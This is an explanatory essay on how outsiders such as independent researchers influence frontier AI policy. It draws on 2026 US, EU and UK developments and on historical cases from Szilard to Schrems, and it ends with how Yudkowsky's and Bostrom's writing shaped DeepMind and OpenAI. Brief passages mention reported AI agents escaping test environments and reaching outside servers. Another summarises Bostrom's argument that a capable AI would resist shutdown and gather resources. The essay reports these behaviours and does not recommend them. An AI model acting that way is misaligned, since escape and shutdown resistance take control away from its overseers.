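# How outsiders influence frontier AI governance, and whether one independent researcher can

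## Who counts as an outsider, and what counts as influence on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AI governance covers the laws, official decisions, company policies and shared norms that determine how those companies build and release their systems. Many people who try to change AI governance are outsiders, meaning they hold no decision-making post in the government or company they want to influence.

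Dana, a hypothetical statistician who works from home, has read every public account of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaping its developer's test environment. She thinks companies should have to report escapes and near misses to a regulator. She doesn't work for an AI company, serve in a legislature, or have an affiliation with an institute. Whose decision could her proposal change?

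### Who decides in late 2026

Company leaders decide when to train and release a model, guided by a safety framework, the company's published rules on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. These leaders can act fast. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in the initial training of its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

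The White House controls some releases case by case. It asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, though Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the model. In June it told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 while officials approved access "customer by customer". Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* quotes that phrase from a reported staff memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

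Congress is weighing bills that would put such powers into law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several, including the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Democrats won both chambers in November under a Republican president, and Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the states may move faster than Congress.

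The European Commission has had enforcement powers over the largest models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

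The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models, but its place in the testing order is uncertain. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US reviewers go first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

An institution's formal power matters to Dana, but so does whether she can give it input. A legislature publishes its bills and holds hearings. Two White House offices reportedly made the GPT-5.6 decision, and Hashim complained that officials had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had still not published the text by September 10, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so Dana could not send corrections.

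The European Commission may be easier for a researcher working from home to reach. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press, even though companies must report them. She was explaining why her officials had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). At least some published findings therefore reach the officials who enforce EU law.

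### The independent researcher, the small organisation and the former insider

Dana is an independent researcher, an outsider who works alone or nearly so, without the backing of a university, company or established institute. *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* (Wehner, 2025) lists fifteen ways to influence an AI company and who could use each. It is a rough guide, since Wehner says he spent one day on it and governance is not his expertise. Many of the fifteen are closed to Dana, who has no billions to invest, no chips to sell and no insurance to underwrite. She could build a tool or a dataset that a company wants, or offer its staff better evidence and arguments. Wehner adds that good arguments also have to reach the right people, and he suggests going through advisers, consultants and trusted newsletters, so even this route may depend on somebody else.

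A small organisation can get access that a lone researcher would struggle to obtain. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is a third-party evaluator that tests AI companies' models and investigates their incidents. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, ABC News reported. Companies can end this kind of access when they choose. They can limit what outside evaluators see and can dispense with their evaluations, according to the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

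A former insider recently worked at the company or agency in question and has credibility because of it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, described its handling of Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The phrase was apt, but it probably also spread because Ball had worked there. By late June he had announced a job at OpenAI. Celia Ford, in the same newsletter that covered GPT-5.6, counted him among a run of economists, philosophers and policy experts whom AI companies had hired. Ford worried that every such hire takes an expert away from nonprofit and public research. The hires also make outsiders' successes harder to count, because a person who changes a company after joining it has done so as an employee.

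Success by one of these people is weak evidence about the others, because each relies on something the others lack. METR's estimate relies on data that Anthropic chose to share. A resigning engineer's warning gets its credibility from what the engineer saw at work and the salary he or she gave up. Without the data or the résumé, the same claims might go unread. President Trump made a series of AI policy changes in autumn 2026 after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned with a public warning. Even if the resignation caused those changes, which the order of events cannot establish, the episode would mostly be evidence about resigning engineers. Dana could conclude that officials were listening to somebody, but not that they would listen to her.

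### Five steps from attention to a lasting decision

People use "influence" for anything from a viral post to a statute, so it helps to divide it into five steps: being noticed, being believed, supplying wording, having the wording adopted, and having it last. Someone who is noticed and believed has won attention, but no decision changes until the wording is adopted.

**Being noticed** means that the decision-maker, or someone who briefs them, knows what the outsider proposes. Ten thousand readers count for little here if they include neither.

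**Being believed** means that the decision-maker accepts the claim and thinks it worth acting on, whether or not they then act. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, saw private demonstrations of Mythos, said that they scared him, and wanted Congress to act. But he added that "we don't know what the answer is", as Hashim's newsletter reported. He was already convinced that there was a problem but had no legislative text to address it.

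**Supplying wording** means giving a decision-maker language they can use with little rework, such as a clause for a bill, a threshold for a safety framework or a procedure for a test. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, shows how much detail this can take. Its author, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, had to decide which developers it covered (those training models with more than 10^26 computing operations), which of them had the heaviest duties (those earning at least $500 million a year), and where and how soon safety incidents had to be reported (to a named state office within 15 days). *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports these details.

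Dana fails at this step. Suppose a Senate aide reads her analysis of unreported near misses, checks two of the cases, finds them sound and calls her. The senator cites her figures at a hearing. A week later, the aide asks what the bill should say. Does an escape count if the agent reached another company's server but changed nothing there? Who must report it, to which office and how soon, and what happens to a company that doesn't? Dana replies that companies need to be far more open. The aide has a draft due on Thursday and uses a definition that a trade association has already sent, which exempts internal tests. As a result, the bill leaves out the near misses Dana wrote about, even though the senator believed her.

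Companies, like legislatures, need wording for their rules. Six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. They have since committed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A person who has a usable draft of those standards in December is better placed to influence them than someone who writes a good essay in March, after the deadline.

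**Adoption** means that someone with the power to put the wording into force does so. HB 286 was already written, and its author was a legislator, which gave him more power than any outsider has. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Most state AI bills are not enacted either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

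**Lasting** means that the adopted wording survives the next court case, election or rival law. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That provision could have undone an outsider's two years of work to get a reporting clause into a state law. In November, the Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, outlined a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. A company's decision can be even easier to undo, since the executive who made it can usually reverse it without asking a legislature.

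People do not always go through these steps in order. A legislative aide may copy a paragraph from a memo and forget who wrote it, so the wording is adopted even though hardly anyone noticed its author. The opposite case, in which every official can name a famous critic but no rule contains the critic's proposals, is easier to see from outside.

### What would have happened anyway

Even if a regulator adopts Dana's clause and it lasts, it may be unclear how much of the result she caused. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person. If a reporting rule had a 60% chance of passing without Dana's memo and a 70% chance with it, her influence on its passage was ten percentage points. She also had influence if the rule would have passed anyway, but six months later or without the part on near misses. Influence on timing is especially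 hard to judge during a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, because several people are usually pushing for the same thing at once.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Dana had stayed silent, so the evidence of influence is always indirect. Dated documents are the best place to start. If an unusual phrase is missing from a draft in June, appears in an outsider's memo in July and is in the August draft, the memo is a likely source. Shared wording without dates is much weaker evidence. HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act both apply above 10^26 operations, but that doesn't show that one was copied from the other, since both thresholds could have come from elsewhere.

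Even when the dates fit, a change can have more than one possible explanation. If an outsider had written to Trahan in October, asking her to let stronger state laws survive, the letter would fall between the July text and the November outline and could explain the change between them. But the election could explain the change without the letter. Trahan's party won the House on November 3, before the outline, and by late November she was reportedly ready to advance the bill without her Republican co-author, as Lau and colleagues noted.

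Decision-makers' accounts are useful evidence of influence because only they know what they read and whom they called, but they also have reasons to slant those accounts. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay only weeks after METR reported its finding about the company's speed, so an observer might have credited METR. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. He had also been calling for a slower pace since September, before METR reported. He neither credited METR nor ruled out its influence, and a chief executive may well prefer to present a delay as his own choice. An account is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests, for example when an official admits to having changed position because of a stranger's email.

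When memory and documents can't show whether someone influenced a decision, it can help to compare it with a similar decision in which that person played no part. In 2026 opponents wrote to politicians in two states to stop AI bills. Utah's bill died after the White House letter. In Connecticut the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. A letter from the White House may carry more weight than one from a trade group, but party loyalty could also explain the whole difference, since the Utah letter went from a Republican administration to a Republican majority leader, while Lamont is a Democrat. A fairer test of Dana's influence would compare two similar committees considering similar bills, where only one committee had heard from her. Such pairs are hard to find, partly because people whose memos went nowhere seldom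 publish an account of it.

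## How have individuals changed policy in other fields?

The physicist Leo Szilard tried twice to change US policy on atomic bombs, and succeeded once. In 1939 he asked the government to look into building them, and it did. In 1945 he asked it not to use one on Japan without warning, but it went on to use two. Historians have studied his case closely, and historians and lawyers have done the same for the biologist Matthew Meselson, the jurist Raphael Lemkin and the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. All four are well known because something came of their efforts, so their cases can help explain how one person changes a policy, but not how often anyone succeeds.

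### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

Szilard was a Hungarian refugee living in New York without a permanent job when he heard in January 1939 that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. If each split released spare neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction, and he feared Germany would turn the reaction into a bomb. So he asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, reluctantly agreed to hold back their results. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie did not agree, and that spring his group reported in *Nature* that fission does release spare neutrons. Szilard and Fermi then published too. By late April, physicists in Germany were writing to the authorities about a possible explosive.

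Szilard could only ask other physicists to withhold their fission results, and one refusal was enough to make it pointless for the rest to comply. In 1940, with Europe at war, a committee of the US National Research Council began reviewing American papers on fission and holding back the sensitive ones, much as he had wanted a year earlier. His argument hadn't changed, but now an official body was making it. The secrecy was still imperfect, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

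By the summer of 1939 Szilard had decided to approach the government, but he had no useful contacts there. He did know Albert Einstein, and together they prepared a letter to President Roosevelt dated August 2. Einstein helped write and revise it and work out how to get it to Roosevelt, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. They gave it to Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised Roosevelt and could get an appointment with him.

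Sachs did not deliver the letter for more than two months. According to the Library of Congress (2020), he waited until he could hand it over in person because he worried that Roosevelt would overlook or misunderstand it. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe. Both accounts may be right, since Germany invaded Poland on September 1. On October 11, Sachs read the letter aloud to Roosevelt and added his own comments on what the research could mean in German hands. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up," and told an aide that this required action.

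Roosevelt responded modestly, setting up a committee of civilian and military representatives under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Within weeks it recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments, and the first grant came to $6,000. When progress was slow, Szilard, who had earlier begged others not to publish, used publication as a threat. He had written a paper on how to set up a chain reaction, and in March 1940 Einstein told Sachs that it would appear in print unless somebody held it up. Roosevelt replied to Sachs on April 5 that he had asked for another meeting, and that Briggs and representatives of the Army and Navy should attend. The letter is among Szilard's papers at the UC San Diego Library.

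Britain had meanwhile gone further. In March 1940 two other refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in Birmingham that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. The British government formed the MAUD Committee to check this, and in July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. It sent its report to Washington and heard nothing for weeks, so the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why. Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his own committee, according to another Nuclear Museum history. Oliphant went to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who helped get the message to Vannevar Bush, head of the US government's new office for wartime research. That October Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and got his backing for a much larger effort.

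Einstein and Szilard's letter to Roosevelt probably brought American reactor research forward, perhaps by a year, but had much less to do with the decision to build a bomb. That is a smaller role than the Nuclear Museum suggests when it calls the letter "vital". The early grants paid for experiments that Fermi and Szilard built on when they started up the first nuclear reactor, in December 1942. But nearly two years after Roosevelt demanded action, the chairman of the committee he had created was keeping the MAUD report, the most important report on the subject, in a safe. Had Szilard never gone to Einstein, that report would still have reached America, and Bush would probably still have been there to read it. Einstein came to regret the letter, and said he would never have lifted a finger had he known that the Germans would fail to make a bomb.

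By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to surrender, and Szilard, who now worked for the bomb project in Chicago, questioned whether the United States still needed the weapon. He again approached Roosevelt through Einstein, who wrote to ask for an appointment, but Roosevelt died before it could take place. His successor, Harry Truman, sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state.

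Szilard and Byrnes met in late May. Szilard argued that using the bomb would set off an arms race with the Soviet Union. Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage, and by Szilard's account he also asked what Congress would think if $2 billion had bought nothing. In *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, Szilard's biographer William Lanouette describes the meeting as a clash between a scientist who had wanted to make the bomb and then wanted to stop, and a politician who couldn't wait to use it. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policymaking had put him off.

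In June Szilard helped write the Franck Report, in which scientists in Chicago warned against a surprise attack on Japan. In July about 70 people on the project signed his petition, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. He sent it through official channels, where General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed it. Truman probably did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

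Szilard had less influence in 1945 than in 1939, even though he knew far more about the bomb by then and worked inside the project. This was partly because he had lost both the person who carried his message in 1939 and the person who listened to it. But lack of access doesn't fully explain his loss of influence, because Byrnes gave him a hearing.

 

Szilard's request had also changed. In 1939 hardly anyone in Washington had a view on uranium, so Roosevelt could agree without overruling anyone, and all he had to provide was a committee and $6,000. In 1945 Szilard wanted officials to hold back a weapon on which they had spent three years and $2 billion. Within days of the meeting in May, a government committee that included Byrnes recommended using it. Secrecy rules also stopped Szilard from taking his case to the public. A better messenger might have got the petition to Truman, but it is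 hard to see who could have persuaded him to agree to it.

### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

After the war, Szilard and other physicists did win a fight in Congress to put civilians rather than the military in charge of atomic energy. *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (The Harvard Crimson, December 1966) called a new petition against chemical and biological weapons perhaps the most impressive joint statement by scientists since that campaign. Meselson, a Harvard biologist known for an experiment that showed how DNA copies itself, was one of the petition's organisers. He had spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he learned what the Army was developing at Fort Detrick, its biological weapons laboratory in Maryland.

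Meselson told the Crimson that biological warfare was militarily inconvenient and socially disastrous. He also argued, in terms a general could accept, that a country with a large nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain from showing poorer countries that germ weapons were a cheap way to kill on the same scale. More than 5,000 scientists signed the petition, but the Johnson administration kept the weapons.

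Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and made Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor, his national security adviser. Nixon asked Kissinger to look into biological weapons, and Kissinger ran into Meselson at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). A stranger would probably have got nowhere with Kissinger this way, but the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* describes a close relationship between the two men over decades and lists unpublished papers that Meselson wrote for Kissinger. The archive also holds a June 1969 letter in which Kissinger thanked Meselson for a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, a new thriller about a deadly microbe.

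Much of the timing came from events that had little to do with Meselson. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah after the Army tested nerve gas nearby, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. The National Security Council began a review in May 1969 and took proposals from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the president's science advisers, among others. On November 25 Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether.

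*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an arsenal that the military took more seriously than is often suggested. The arsenal held two lethal agents, three that incapacitated people and two that killed crops. The Army replenished its stocks every year, and military doctrine treated the lethal weapons as a deterrent against biological attack. A common explanation of Nixon's decision is that he gave up very little, because the military had a low opinion of weapons that act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread back to the side that released them. The Nixon Foundation writes that the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that they were unnecessary.

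Jonathan Tucker pointed out in *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that secret field trials had in fact shown that the weapons could kill on a mass scale. He thought it more plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in hostile hands, and that Nixon wanted other countries to believe, wrongly, that germ weapons weren't worth the effort. He named the criticism over Vietnam as another likely factor.

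The fear of a poor man's atomic bomb is close to what Meselson had been arguing for years, so he may have helped to put it into the review, though defence planners could have thought of it without him. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary (2013) of Tucker and Mahan's study attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors, which is consistent with Meselson being one influence among several. With the review under way and so many agencies contributing, Nixon would probably have cut the programme back anyway, but Meselson may have led him to cut it further.

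Meselson has a stronger claim to credit for Nixon's later decision on toxins, poisons that living things produce but that chemists can sometimes make in a laboratory. Nixon's announcement had left it unclear whether the Army could keep working with them. Meselson wrote a paper on the question for Kissinger, and in February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits that decision to Meselson alone. This deserves some caution because it comes from the introduction to an interview with him, but it is believable. Far fewer people were pressing Nixon about toxins than about germ weapons in general, and Meselson had a written answer ready when Kissinger needed one.

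The renunciation has lasted in the United States, and it helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, an international ban that opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme.

### Raphael Lemkin and the word "genocide"

Raphael Lemkin wanted an international law against destroying nations, races and religious groups, and he succeeded in 1948 after a failed attempt in 1933. He was a prosecutor in Warsaw who had studied the killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire, according to the House of the Wannsee Conference's *Raphael Lemkin*. In 1933 he wrote a proposal for a conference of criminal lawyers in Madrid, using the terms "barbarity" and "vandalism". Poland's foreign minister forbade him to attend, so someone else read it out. The delegates showed little enthusiasm and shelved it, according to Transatlantic Perspectives'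 *Raphael Lemkin*.

Lemkin fled Poland after the German invasion and reached the United States, where he taught law and advised the War Department. In his 1944 book *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* he coined "genocide" from the Greek *genos* (race or tribe) and the Latin *-cide* (killing). The word referred specifically to what he wanted to outlaw, unlike "barbarity," which could describe almost any cruelty.

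Allied prosecutors used the word "genocide" in the Nuremberg indictment of 1945. The judges left it out of their verdict, which covered only crimes connected with the war, so most of what Nazi Germany had done to its own citizens in peacetime went unpunished. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Lemkin was at Nuremberg when he learned that 49 members of his family, including his parents, had died in the Holocaust. He came back determined to make genocide a crime under international law, and began lobbying national delegations at the early sessions of the United Nations.

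Raphael Lemkin had no government backing him. In December 1946 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, sponsored by Cuba, India and Panama, that declared genocide a crime and called for a treaty. The UN secretariat then had Lemkin and two other jurists help with a draft. *Raphael Lemkin Coined Word Genocide* (The Tyee, 2025) reports that British diplomats called him "a persistent bugger". Committees worked on the text for nearly two years, and on December 9, 1948, 55 states voted for the Genocide Convention while Lemkin listened to the roll call. *Negotiating the Convention on the Punishment and Prevention of the Crime* (Facing History & Ourselves) takes its account of that scene from one of his biographers.

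The treaty those states adopted was narrower than the one he wanted. It left out political and economic groups, as well as cultural genocide, a provision especially important to him, according to The Forward's *The Man Who Coined ‘Genocide’*. Because the treaty excluded political groups, the hundreds of thousands of communists murdered by the Indonesian army and its allies in 1965 were not legally victims of genocide, as Engelsberg Ideas' *The Genocide Convention and its discontents* points out. Prosecutors must also prove that a killer meant to destroy the group itself, which is much harder than proving intent to kill.

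The Genocide Convention came into force in January 1951, without the United States. Some senators feared that other countries would use it against racial segregation, and the Senate left it unratified for decades. Lemkin died in 1959 and was largely forgotten for many years, according to EHRI, a Holocaust research network. From 1967, Senator William Proxmire gave more than 3,000 speeches in favour of ratification. The United States ratified the Convention in 1988, 29 years after Lemkin's death, and much of the credit for that step belongs to Proxmire.

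The evidence that Lemkin supplied the wording is about as strong as such evidence gets. The word "genocide" did not exist before his book, and within four years it was in an indictment, a UN resolution and a treaty. Even without him, though, the mass murder of civilians would have become an international crime. Other lawyers had already put "crimes against humanity" into the Nuremberg charter, and the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights the day after the Convention. Lemkin opposed the Declaration, Engelsberg Ideas notes, because he feared it would weaken his treaty. Without him, governments would probably have relied on those broader ideas, and a separate law on the destruction of groups might have come much later or not at all.

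### Max Schrems and transatlantic data

Schrems did not need anyone to introduce him, because EU law obliged a regulator to deal with him. A 1995 directive let companies send personal data out of the EU only if the data would have adequate protection abroad. In 2000 the European Commission decided that American companies provided this protection if they signed up to the Safe Harbour principles. Several thousand companies had joined by 2015. But US national security requirements took precedence over the principles. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence agencies, began to reveal how much data they were collecting, including from Facebook.

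That same month Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked the Irish Data Protection Commissioner to stop Facebook's Dublin company from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner, Billy Hawkes, took up 22 of Schrems's other complaints but rejected this one, according to The Irish Times' *High Court ruling opens way to bigger victory for activists*. Hawkes believed the European Commission's 2000 decision bound him, and he dismissed the complaint as "frivolous or vexatious". IAPP's *Court rules Irish DPC must investigate Schrems* explains that Irish courts take that phrase to mean futile or hopeless rather than silly.

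A rejected memo usually goes no further, but the directive quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Schrems (Judgment)* (2015) requires a regulator to "hear claims lodged by any person" about the handling of their data and inform them of the outcome. People can also challenge the regulator's decision in court. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which was highly critical of the surveillance and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Hawkes was really bound. Eight governments, the Commission and the European Parliament made submissions. By then Schrems was hardly a lone student, since he had four lawyers and the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland had joined the case.

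On October 6, 2015, the judges ruled that a regulator must be able to examine such a complaint whatever the Commission has decided. They also went beyond the question, interpreting "adequate" protection as protection essentially equivalent to the EU's own and striking down the Safe Harbour decision.

*Institutionalizing personal data protection in times of institutional distrust* (Azoulai and van Der Sluis, 2016) traces that result to two individuals, Snowden and Schrems. It also reports that the Commission concluded in November 2013 that Safe Harbour "cannot be maintained" as it stood, but chose to renegotiate it with the United States because revoking it would have hurt the companies that used it. Without Schrems's complaint, the two sides would probably have revised Safe Harbour on whatever terms they found convenient. Somebody else might have sued later, but the Commission had shown no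 wish to adopt a test as strict as the court's.

The court's test has stayed in place while the agreements have changed. The Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbour in 2016, and the court struck that down too in 2020, in another case involving Schrems. In both rulings, the judges found that US surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, followed in 2023.

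How much Schrems gained depends on how much the three EU-US data-transfer arrangements differ. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, calls the third "largely a copy" of the others. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) describes more change. The United States went further to meet EU demands in the second arrangement than in the first, and the third rests on a presidential order meant to limit bulk collection of foreigners' data. The third also includes a new review body for complaints about surveillance, though a president can change the order that protects its independence. Schrems seems to have won Europeans some safeguards on paper, but the transfers he objected to have continued.

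The third framework was still valid on December 1, 2026, according to the law firm Advokatfirman Delphi's *Trump V. Slaughter* (2026), but it faces several challenges. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, in September 2025, and his appeal is before the Court of Justice. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The EU had relied on that agency to enforce the framework independently. On July 31 the EU's data protection board asked the European Commission to examine the consequences, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026). Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new complaint but had not filed it by November 19, when more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework, according to Duball's *EU, US officials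 unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

### Private access, a new concept and a right to be heard

Private access was the fastest of these routes. Roosevelt issued an order within days of one meeting about Szilard's warning, and Meselson could send his papers to the official who was running the review. Szilard relied on Einstein's name and Sachs's appointment, and Meselson knew Kissinger before Kissinger had any power, so neither man got access by writing to a stranger. Access can also end suddenly, as Szilard's did when Roosevelt died. Dana, the statistician who works from home, would need someone like Sachs who could get an appointment and understood her proposal well enough to defend it in the meeting.

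Anyone can coin a term, and a good one can spread without its author, but Lemkin spent years pressing delegates to use his. The vote in Paris came fifteen years after Madrid, and it took the murder of millions of people to make governments receptive. Governments then decided what the word would cover. If Dana named the near misses that worry her and the name caught on, legislators could still define it to exclude internal tests.

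Using a legal right to be heard requires the least status or influence. Schrems was a student who held no office and had no powerful friends, and he won even though the regulator had turned him away and the Commission preferred to negotiate. To do the same, Dana would have to find a legal provision that obliges an AI regulator to answer her. This approach is also better suited to stopping policies than to designing them. Schrems got judges to annul two agreements, but the Commission and the US government wrote the replacements.

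Each of the four also benefited from events he had not caused, and most had done their work beforehand. Lemkin had drafted a law more than a decade before the UN wanted one. Meselson had studied biological weapons for six years when Nixon ordered a review, and Schrems already had complaints pending with the Irish regulator when Snowden's disclosures appeared. Someone who began studying the subject only after such an event would probably have been too late.

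Fame is a poor guide to how much difference these interventions made. Einstein and Szilard's letter is the best known, yet the United States might well have built the bomb without it. Meselson's paper on toxins is obscure, but it dealt with a narrow question that an official had to settle within weeks and that few other people were trying to answer. Dana is more likely to find an opportunity like Meselson's than one like Szilard's.

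## How have outsiders' writings reached AI companies and governments?

Dana can publish an essay without anyone's permission, and several essays and books about AI have reached people who run companies or governments. It is usually easy to show that a text reached them, because readers often mention in public what they have read, but very few say what they would have done without it.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

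Eliezer Yudkowsky did not finish school or attend university to completion, according to bb.lv's *Искусственный сверхинтеллект уничтожит человечество, это только вопрос времени* (2026). In 2000 he co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to build superhuman AI himself. Within a few years he decided that such an AI would probably be lethal unless someone first worked out how to control its goals. He argued this in papers and hundreds of blog posts, many on LessWrong, a forum he founded. A New York Times profile, excerpted by Currier (2025) in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, calls him "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher".

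His institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with support from the investor Peter Thiel. Two of the speakers in August 2010, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were about to start an AI company called DeepMind and wanted Thiel's money. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Hassabis got the two founders a proper meeting with a prepared remark about chess, which Thiel played seriously. Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first major investor, and Google bought the company in 2014.

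People who were there have described how the conference led to the investment, so this link is fairly well documented. Yudkowsky's writing had built an institute and an audience, which brought the founders and Thiel together, but the essays themselves don't seem to have persuaded Thiel to invest. Hassabis was already looking for a way to reach Thiel and would probably have found another. Without the summit, though, DeepMind might have started a year or so later, because few investors in 2010 would fund research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

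Legg shared Yudkowsky's worry about AI, even while he was building it. In 2011 he told LessWrong's readers that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered disease.

Nick Bostrom was a more conventional authority, an Oxford professor who ran a research institute there. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that an AI far more capable than humans in most domains could be dangerous without any malice. He reasoned that an extremely capable machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine stays switched on and gathers resources. People who wanted to switch it off, or who needed those resources themselves, would be in its way. He also thought that the first developer to build such an AI might gain a lead that nobody could close. Yudkowsky had made much of this case earlier and Bostrom cited him, so the book brought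 Yudkowsky's ideas to people who would not have read LessWrong.

In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book in a blog post in February 2015 and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a follow-up he thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and several others for reading drafts. On May 25 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men and others had announced in December 2015.

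Dated documents connect Bostrom's book, two readers and a company within sixteen months. The evidence about Yudkowsky depends more on Altman's word. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was by then one of OpenAI's harshest critics, and Altman may have had a motive to present him as a founder of what he was attacking. But Altman had no such motive in 2015, when he sent his draft to the head of MIRI and praised Bostrom, and both acts fit what he wrote in 2023.

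A warning about AI can hasten its development because readers learn from it that the technology would be immensely powerful as well as dangerous. An investor may act only on the claim about power. A founder who believes both claims can still conclude that somebody will build it anyway and that it should be somebody careful. Each careful founder then adds to the competition the others face. Altman wanted a competitor to Google, which owned DeepMind. In 2021 Dario Amodei and others who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, largely over concerns about safety. Szilard had reasoned similarly about Germany and the atomic bomb in 1939.

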